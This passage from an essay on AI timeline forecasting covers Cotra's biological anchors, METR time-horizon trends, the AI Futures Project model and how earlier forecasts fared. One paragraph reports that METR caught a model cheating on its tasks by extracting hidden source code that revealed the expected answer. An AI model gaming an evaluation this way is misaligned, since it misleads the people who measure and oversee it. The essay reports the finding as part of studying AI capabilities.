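Three of Cotra's six anchors use this formula with different horizons. The short horizon has a median of 32 seconds, the medium one 8.8 hours and the long one about a year.

The genome anchor also uses a horizon of years, but assumes the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than all possible brains, and that engineers might do the same. Cotra doubted that they could design such a compact network quickly.

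The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's computing rate by a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raises this a thousandfold, partly because AI systems need much more experience than people. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for example, trained on about 10,000 human lifetimes of play in the video game StarCraft.

The evolution anchor adds up the computing done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons. Cotra assumes that 10²¹ of these ancestors were alive at any time, each doing about as much computing as a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP per second), for 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

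Cotra then lowered the probability of needing only amounts of compute that companies could already have used, reasoning that somebody would have built a transformative model if so little were enough. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

Her projections of what developers can afford turn the requirements into dates. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists the main ones. In these projections, the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending then doubles about every two years, slowing as it approaches a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years. Better algorithms halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit, and both the rate and the limit depend on the anchor.

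The dates in the table come from a simplified version of this calculation. It starts from 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, which one of Cotra's worked examples implies, and assumes that each trend continues without slowing until it reaches its limit.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight | Year in which the median becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2027 |
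| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 2035 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2042 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2043 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2062 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2077 |
| None of these | Larger than any anchor predicts | 10% | Not this century |

Putting all the weight on one anchor can move the date by fifty years. The simplified dates are probably too early, especially the later ones, since Cotra's full model gives only about an even chance of high-level machine intelligence this century under the evolution anchor. With all the anchors combined, the full model gives a median of 2052 and a 10% chance by 2031, according to Epoch AI. Cotra's own median, which also accounted for factors outside the model, was 2050.

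The choice of weights matters less than this range suggests, because the early and late anchors roughly cancel out. Scott Alexander's February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* questions whether to combine so many anchors. A weighted mixture makes sense if the anchors are rival hypotheses and one of them is right. If they are all rough measurements of the same quantity, a statistician would combine them into a single estimate with a much narrower spread, making very early and very late dates less likely.

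Projections of price and spending can move the date as far as the anchors do. Hadshar ran Cotra's model with forecasts of price, spending and efficiency from superforecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. The superforecasters expected spending to double only every 8.4 years and prices to halve every 4.1 years. These inputs moved the median to about 2090, even though the superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did. By July 2023, when Hadshar published the comparison, a training run had cost more than the $35 million that the superforecasters expected for the largest run by the end of 2024.

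### Where the sufficiency assumption enters

Each anchor assumes that a training run of the stated size would produce a transformative model, given the methods of 2020 and a few more years of engineering. This is a fairly generous version of the sufficiency assumption, because Cotra counts any training run that uses the right amount of compute, even if it looks nothing like her sketch.

The 10% for "none of these" covers two cases. In the first, the sufficiency assumption is false because the way networks learn is fundamentally limited, perhaps because training always gets stuck at a mediocre solution even though a much better one exists. In the second, the assumption is true, but deep learning needs even more compute than evolution used, so it would hardly help anyone build HLMI this century.

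Cotra argues for a low probability that a training run using as much compute as all of evolution would fall short, by comparing AI with evolution. Training AlphaStar took less compute than evolution used in one second, and by that point evolution had produced nothing better than a tiny jellyfish. If learning algorithms are already so much more efficient than natural selection, evolution's total compute ought to be enough. The argument is weaker than it looks, because AlphaStar had to learn only one game, while the jellyfish had to find food and reproduce. Cotra thought 25% could also be defensible, but did not see how anyone would defend 50% or more.

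The model puts 10% on "none of these" anchors being right, and assumes that in those cases nobody develops TAI before 2100, even by a different method. Hadshar's figures can be used to estimate how this affects the date. The full model gives a 46% chance of TAI by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Dividing by 0.9 gives the chances if one of the anchors is right, 51% and 87%, so without the 10% the median would be just before 2050. With 25% on "none of these", the chance by 2050 falls to 38%, and linear interpolation puts the median around 2070. With more than about 42%, the median is after 2100 under Cotra's projections, and with more than 50% it is after 2100 however cheap chips become.

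### What faster algorithms are worth

Algorithmic efficiency measures how few operations a method needs to reach a given result. Halving the number of operations helps a developer as much as doubling the computer's speed. Forecasters multiply the two kinds of progress and call the product effective compute.

Take the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP as fixed. With Cotra's projections, a developer can afford about 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, so the gap is a factor of about 60 million, or 26 doublings. Cheaper compute supplies 0.4 doublings a year and higher spending 0.5. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every *d* years from 2020 onwards, the gap closes *T* years after 2025, where

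0.9*T* + (*T* + 5)/*d* = 26.

The requirement becomes affordable in 2045 if efficiency doubles every three years, in 2042 if it doubles every two years, and in 2036 if it doubles every year.

This calculation doesn't limit how far algorithms can improve, but Cotra's model does. For the medium-horizon anchor, she assumed that better algorithms could reduce the compute requirement about a thousandfold in total, which is ten doublings of efficiency. With this limit, the date is 2043 whether efficiency doubles every year or every two years. At the faster rate, algorithms would reach the limit by 2030, and cheaper compute and more spending would have to close the rest of the gap, which would take until 2043. At the slower rate, algorithms would reach the limit in 2040, which is still before 2043.

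### Does the brain say anything about the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for warning about the dangers of AI, objected in 2021 that nobody can use the brain's computing rate to predict when AGI will arrive. He argued that developers use compute differently from the brain, so the amount they need depends on what they know about building minds, which can change suddenly. Likewise, nobody in 1880 could have used the energy a bird uses to predict when people would fly.

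*Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, is partly an imaginary dialogue. In it, Cotra's side points out that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have given a date around 2050. Yudkowsky answers that two years before the end of the world someone will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI thirty years away. Consistency over time is evidence against the suspicion that the method always puts AGI thirty years away, but it doesn't show that the date is right.

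Alexander's main reply on Cotra's behalf is that her model already includes new methods as algorithmic progress. With unlimited compute, a program could play perfect Go by searching through every possible game, so a cleverer Go program only makes something possible more efficient. This is true, but it makes the date predictable only if new ideas arrive at a fairly steady rate. An idea that cut the compute needed for training by a factor of a billion overnight would also count as algorithmic progress, and nobody could have predicted its timing from the trend in efficiency.

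Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, defended the report differently. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of the critique is about assumptions the report explicitly does not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky presents the method as a way to set limits on the date. If developers will be able to afford an inefficient route to TAI by the middle of the century, a more efficient route can only bring the date forward. This reasoning again depends on the sufficiency assumption, because the inefficient route has to work.

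Read this way, the model is compatible with much of what Yudkowsky believed. According to Alexander's review, Yudkowsky expected AGI earlier than Cotra did because he thought either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s. So far the evidence favors quick success for deep learning. Alexander sees only one notable break in the trends since the report, which came in 2024 when developers began letting models reason at length before answering. He does not consider it the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind.

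### An earlier date in 2022

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median date for TAI ten years earlier, to 2040. She gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative", come to think it more likely that training with short horizons would be enough, and seen faster progress than she expected. She also had reasons to expect TAI later, namely possible regulation, the size of the investments required and the difficulty of turning AI's abilities into economic growth.

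Some of the ten years therefore reflect an easier milestone. Oddly, the new forecast's probability of TAI rises by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only one point a year in the following decade. If TAI has not arrived by 2040, the forecast implies only a 20% chance that it will arrive by 2050. This would make sense for someone who expects deep learning either to succeed by about 2040 or to stall for lack of money or ideas.

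### Why the 2020 date looks too late

In the 2026 review, Alexander argues that Cotra was right about the hard questions: progress has come mainly from more compute, improvements in method have acted as multipliers of compute, and spending has grown roughly as she expected. Yet most current forecasts that assume deep learning is enough put AGI well before 2050.

Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later version of the model. In that version, from 2023, Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which improved about threefold a year instead of the expected 30%. When Crox put the measured values into Davidson's model,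 the date became 2030.

On these figures, effective compute grew about 3.0 times as fast each year as expected. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3, and longer training runs and other differences for the remaining 1.3. Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on her estimate of algorithmic progress. Her main evidence was a finding by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers can improve directly on a narrow benchmark but have no transformative model to practice on. Later research suggested assuming faster progress than the AlexNet rate instead, because efficiency improves slowly on tasks where researchers have already found the easy gains, as in image recognition, and much faster at the frontier.

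Alexander thinks that correcting this one input would have brought the forecast very close to current ones. The worked example supports this only in part. If efficiency triples every year without limit, the medium-horizon requirement becomes affordable in 2032, close to Crox's result. With Cotra's thousandfold limit, efficiency stops improving after a little over six years and the date is still 2043. To arrive at an early date, a forecaster in 2020 would have had to reject both Cotra's rate of algorithmic improvement and her limit on it.

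The choice of anchor also matters much less if effective compute keeps growing at the measured rate. GPT-3 used roughly 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from there, it reaches the median for the lifetime anchor around 2025, the short-horizon anchor around 2028, the medium-horizon anchor around 2031 and the evolution anchor around 2038. These dates span thirteen years, compared with fifty in the table. But sustaining this rate until 2038 would require a trillion times the effective compute of 2026, and much of the growth so far has come from rapid increases in spending, which cannot continue for long.

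Neither AGI nor TAI has arrived, so it is still unknown whether 2050 is too late, and Alexander judges the date against other people's current forecasts. Someone who takes Cotra's definition of TAI literally can still expect annual economic growth of 20% or more to begin only in the 2040s. The measurements show that she underestimated how fast effective compute would grow, but not how much of it is enough. Later forecasters have also estimated a requirement without basing it on the brain. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the original AI Futures Model derived the effective compute needed to automate coding from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete.

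In one test of the anchors, Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor has been ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are not yet AGI. This seems mistaken, because Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, not of the tasks the trained model can do. LLMs learn mostly by predicting the next fragment of text, which is about as short a horizon as possible, and they now complete some tasks that take people hours. That is evidence for the short-horizon anchor, although developers also train these models with rewards for longer tasks. Also, at the measured growth rate, effective compute has not yet reached this anchor's median, so the absence of AGI does not rule the anchor out.

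### A wrong input or a respectable date

Some readers of the review suggested a different cause for the error. Forecasters may start with a date that their colleagues and funders will find reasonable, then adjust the inputs until the model produces it. On this view, if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed another input and still arrived at about 2050. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky makes the related accusation that Open Philanthropy reached its beliefs about dates by invalid reasoning and let them guide its funding.

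The model leaves room for this. Cotra chose the weights largely by judgment, and sincere people have used the same framework to get very different dates. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, used other inputs and found TAI most likely between 2025 and 2040. The superforecasters' inputs gave 2090. Cotra's 2022 revision also went in the same direction as opinion around her, and most of her reasons for it had little to do with any measured input.

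Other evidence makes deliberate or unconscious adjustment less likely. Alexander considered the suggestion and found that the study Cotra used was almost the only suitable one available at the time. Even without her downward adjustment, the study's halving time of 16 months means an improvement of about 70% a year, far below the threefold yearly improvement that Epoch AI measured later. Her estimate of $1 billion for the largest training run of 2025 was bold, and in 2023 it still looked more than ten times too high. A forecaster trying to protect a late date would probably have chosen a lower figure. An answer of 2050 was not particularly safe in 2020 either, since the latest survey of AI researchers had put HLMI at 2061.

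The two explanations are compatible. The misjudged rate explains how the model produced a late date, and social pressure could explain why nobody at Open Philanthropy examined that rate more closely. If the result had been 2030, colleagues would probably have asked for better evidence for every input. Cotra's model used a single rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, thought such fixed values made the model overconfident. Alexander adds that a range of possible rates would plausibly have shown how much the result depended on this input and given a very early date more probability.

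## Dates if deep learning is enough: extending measured trends

Forecasters can estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive by measuring what AI systems already do and extending the trend, instead of guessing from the brain how much computing power HLMI needs. They most often use METR's time horizon, which summarizes performance on many different tasks as a single number that has grown fairly steadily since 2019.

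### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*:

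*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ).

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR initially estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply that *b* is about 0.8 and that GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks. Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading systems on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

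A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. An experienced employee might do it much faster.

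### From 12 hours to a working year

METR measured a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, so the horizon must double about 7.4 times to reach it (log₂(2,000/12) ≈ 7.4). The date depends on how long each doubling takes. In its notes on Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimates a doubling time of 89 days for the trend since 2024 and about seven months for the trend since 2019. Several later estimates are close to four months.

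| Time per doubling | 2,000 hours | 6,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Late 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Four months | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 |
| Seven months | Mid-2030 | Spring 2031 |

With a doubling time of four months, tripling the target task length adds only about six months. Forecasters who disagree about whether an AI system must complete one-year or three-year tasks to replace a programmer will give similar dates if they expect the same doubling time. Assuming a doubling time of seven months instead of 89 days makes the date two and a half years later.

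The doubling time partly depends on which tasks METR includes. When it replaced its 170 original tasks with 228 partly different ones, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. That change alone brings the 2,000-hour date forward by five months.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes forecasting from the slower trend in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but a month later the researcher already considered the forecasts much too conservative. An increase from 5 to 12 hours is well over half of the two doublings that the trend allowed for the whole year.

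### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The project's later model forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI system that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company.

The model's inputs include the growth of computing power, the number of researchers, the rate at which algorithms improve, and METR's time horizons. It estimates how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes and how long the horizon must be for an automated coder. It also includes a feedback loop in which a company that has automated part of its coding improves its algorithms faster and reaches the next doubling sooner.

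In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The dates differ because they made different judgments about the model's inputs and about what it leaves out.

The project's August 2026 update gave dates for the case where progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no delays from regulation, agreements between companies or a company's decision to stop. Such delays are a real possibility, since Anthropic's chief executive has called for slower progress.

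In the model, more effective compute keeps lengthening the horizon until AI can do all the coding, which relies on the sufficiency assumption. This assumes less than the claim that larger language models are enough. METR's trend already includes the effect of new methods, such as training models to reason at length, so extending it assumes that ideas of this size will keep arriving about as often. If automated coding needs a much larger idea, the trend could show no sign of slowing until shortly before it flattens.

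An automated coder would also be far from HLMI. Researchers would still have to automate the choice of experiments, build capable robots and make it all cheaper than human labor, so a person could accept Kokotajlo's 2028 date and still expect HLMI in the 2040s.

### Whether the trend accelerates

The model behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The blogger titotal, a physicist, objected mainly that the curve had little theoretical justification, fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly, and made the forecast depend very little on what AI systems could do at the time (*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, 2025).

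The starting point matters little because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. Any number of doublings would take less than 40 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite by June 2029. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, it reaches 2,000 hours in about 22 months. If the best system at the start could only do tasks that take a human one second, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours just 15 months later. With a constant four-month doubling time, the same lower starting point would delay it by more than five years.

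The AI Futures Project accepted some of titotal's criticisms and revised the model, but still thought acceleration was likely. Its main reason is that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a two-year project can usually manage a four-year one, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require learning something new. An AI system with all the general skills of a person could do human tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite.

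This is a good argument that the curve must bend upwards at some point if AI is to match people at everything. It doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% per doubling is right. It also can't support the sufficiency assumption, because it assumes that AI will acquire those general skills.

METR's early data, on models released between 2019 and March 2025, fit a constant doubling time much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. After GPT-5's release, a commenter in tdo's thread noted that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* implied an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's. In May 2026, the longest 80% horizon METR had published was still only 3 hours 6 minutes.

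The best evidence for acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unpublished data and staff interviews. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast at well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that estimate very uncertain.

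thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that this puts AI's effect on research several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that the measure covers easily checked tasks, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If so, some of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

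### Tasks that no longer challenge the best models

METR needs tasks that the best models sometimes fail, and it has few left. It describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 task set, which METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called nearly saturated. The set has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of these and uses estimates for the rest. It put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. That range spans about two doublings, or eight months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

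Cheating makes the newest measurements even harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than with any other public model on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts. Counting them as failures could hide an ability the model has, while counting them as successes would credit it with work it didn't do.

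In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

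This matters for the AI Futures Project's route to HLMI, because research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running. If AI systems write all the code but people still make those decisions, research will speed up less than you would expect from the length of the coding tasks the systems can complete.

### More reliable success and real work

Employers need more than a 50% success rate. GPT-5's measured task horizon is 5.5 times as long at 50% reliability as at 80%, a difference of 2.5 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about ten months after the 50% horizon.

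METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would take many more tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the estimate. If GPT-5's fitted curve held at 99% reliability, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute, roughly eight doublings below its 50% horizon. At one doubling every four months, the 99% horizon would reach a given task length nearly three years after the 50% horizon did. But people also fail at long tasks, and METR's human times exclude failed attempts, so HLMI may not need 99% reliability on everything.

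The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Using OpenAI's and Google's data on internal tasks, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's trend give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, AI reaches any given horizon 20 months later. In the example, it would reach a horizon of one working year in spring 2030 instead of mid-2028.

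A slower rate of growth would matter more than this delay. Naam read OpenAI's first set of data, from January to July 2026, as flat. After OpenAI published more data in November, Naam said the 80% horizon had grown far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicted.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could handle at a fixed, fairly low success rate must have more than doubled in seven months. A rough fit of METR's curve to the four percentages gives a doubling every three to five months.

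Both findings can be true if the agents are getting better at hard tasks while still failing at some easy ones, which would hold down the 80% horizon. Success also varies with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Researchers may also give the agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

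Outside software, a short doubling time doesn't necessarily mean that success rates are rising fast. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to rate AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work. The length of task that models completed at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in any of METR's trends. But success hardly depended on length. On their fitted curve, doubling a task's length lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points, so each doubling of the horizon raised success by about the same amount. On GPT-5's curve, a doubling would raise success by about 14 points near the 50% mark.

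Mertens and colleagues expect that, if recent trends continue, AI will do 88% to 97% of such tasks at a minimally sufficient level by 2030, and 78% to 91% of them better than an average worker. They consider these figures an upper bound because progress may slow. Even if the figures proved accurate, AI would fall short of HLMI. The study also left out physical work.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to tasks such as self-driving and operating a computer, with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for one kind of work is a thousandth as long as for another, it is ten doublings behind. That is a lag of more than three years if horizons double every four months, and almost six if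 they double every seven. Since HLMI has to do every task, its date depends on the kind of work that AI takes longest to master.

### If computing power grows more slowly

The trend may not last, because developers cannot keep raising their spending on computing power so quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

One of Ord's reasons is that developers have been scaling up training with rewards from a very low base. If this training uses 1% of a company's training compute, the company can multiply it by 99 while only doubling the total. Another 99-fold increase would then multiply the new total by about 50. Part of the rapid progress since 2024 may therefore have come from an expansion that developers cannot repeat with so little extra compute.

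If the horizon doubled every four months until the end of 2026 and every eight months after that, it would reach a working year in early 2030 instead of mid-2028. The feedback in the AI Futures Project's model would offset some of this delay, but automated researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a major obstacle in computing power, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, though Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The next two or three years matter most for the automated coder, because if it arrives by 2028, a shortage that begins in 2029 could delay only HLMI.

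### How earlier forecasts have done

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

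Todd's forecasts show how extending a trend can go wrong. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or progress would return to the earlier trend, so many of the forecasts were halfway between the two. The faster trend continued. Todd did better on METR's 80% horizon, predicting six hours by the end of 2026 when most forecasters predicted three.

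*AI 2027* did well by this standard. Todd cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. If that pace continued, the superhuman coder the scenario placed in March 2027 would arrive between about May and December of that year. Its revenue forecast was too low. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

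Some forecasts, however, were accurate or may prove too high. The median respondent in the survey that Epoch AI analysed predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the AI companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

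The largest underestimates were on mathematics and programming benchmarks, whose answers a computer can check. Todd's comparison is therefore good evidence against assuming that progress on such tasks will soon slow to its earlier pace. It gives less reason to expect equally fast progress on work that requires judgment or physical skill. The trend also held throughout the 18 months, so the comparison cannot show how well trend-followers would do if it broke.

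## Dates if deep learning is not enough: waiting for a new idea

People who doubt deep learning often argue that it will not be enough for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so researchers will need a new paradigm, and that new paradigms take a long time to find, so HLMI is far off. Someone can agree that a new paradigm is needed and still reject the conclusion, because it depends on how long finding one is likely to take.

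Scott Alexander tries to estimate that wait in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He treats AI methods as a family tree and asks how far back the missing method would branch off. Today's chatbots descend from the transformer, which descends from deep learning, which descends from the neural networks of the 1950s. Yann LeCun thinks large language models (LLMs) were a wrong turn but expects the first AGI to use deep learning, so he is waiting for about as big a change as the transformer was. Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else, which would be a larger change. In an earlier reply to Alexander, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered "Probably so".

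### A clock that starts at the last advance

Alexander's estimate uses the Lindy effect. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* introduces this as the theory that a technology's or idea's remaining life expectancy is proportional to its age. The transformer has been the latest advance of its size for nine years, so the next one will probably come in about nine more years.

The rule follows from one assumption, that today is a random moment between the last advance and the next. The fraction of the interval that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the last advance came *a* years ago and the next is more than *x* years away, that fraction must be less than *a*/(*a* + *x*). The chance of waiting more than *x* years is therefore

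*a* / (*a* + *x*).

The median wait is *a* years. There is a 25% chance that the wait is shorter than *a*/3 years and a 25% chance that it is longer than 3*a* years. The table applies the rule to four of the advances on Alexander's list, counting from 2026.

| Size of the missing idea | Last one | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering | 2024 | 2027 | 2028 | 2032 |
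| Transformer | 2017 | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |
| Multi-layer network | 1967 | 2046 | 2085 | 2203 |

Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs an idea as large as deep learning should give that idea a 25% chance of arriving within about five years, which is roughly when believers in LLMs expect AGI. This is a good reply to anyone who rules out the early 2030s, but a weaker one to someone who only thinks a long wait is quite likely, because the same rule gives a 25% chance that such an idea won't arrive until after 2074.

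### What counts as an advance

The dates in the table differ by decades because the missing idea could be anything from a better way of reasoning to a replacement for neural networks. Even for an idea of a given size, the estimated wait depends on which past advances count as comparable.

Alexander lists four advances since 2010: deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning at length in 2024. They came 7, 5 and 2 years apart, or 4.7 years on average. If advances keep arriving at random at this average rate, the chance of waiting more than *x* years from now for the next one is e^(−*x*/4.7), however long ago the last one came, and the median wait is 3.2 years.

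If HLMI needs three such ideas and each can be found only after the previous one, the median wait is about 12.5 years, which means the late 2030s. If separate teams could look for all three at once, each with the same average wait of 4.7 years, the median would be 7.4 years.

However, the advances of 2022 and 2024 were improvements to LLMs, which the sufficiency assumption allows. Someone who rejects that assumption is waiting for a larger advance. If only deep learning and the transformer count, there have been two such advances in the 59 years since 1967, or one every 29.5 years. At that rate, the median wait for the next one is about 20 years, until 2046.

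Alexander also chose the list in hindsight, and it includes only ideas that led to LLMs. It leaves out ideas that once looked important but led nowhere. It also leaves out backpropagation, the method of working out how to adjust the parameters in every layer. Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, so including it would break up the 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010.

The list can at least show how wrong the Lindy rule can be. In 2009, the last listed advance was 42 years old, so the rule would have given about a 2% chance of another within a year, and deep learning came in 2010. In 1968, one year after the multi-layer network, it would have given about a 2% chance that the next advance would take until at least 2010. These are the worst years to apply the rule, and it would do better at a random time. But nobody knows whether 2026 is at the start of a long wait, like 1968, or just before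 a new advance, like 2009.

The next large idea may already exist, and this possibility favors earlier dates. Few people in 2018 would have put the transformer on a list of landmarks in AI, and a paper published in 2023 could look just as important by 2030.

Another problem with Alexander's rule suggests later dates. The rule estimates when the next idea of a given size will arrive, but that idea may not be the one HLMI needs. The transformer was a very large advance, and if the skeptics are right, it did not supply what was missing. Suppose advances arrive every 4.7 years on average, and each has a one-in-three chance of being the right one. The average wait for the right one is 14 years and the median is 9.7 years, three times the median wait for any advance.

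### Counting from 1956

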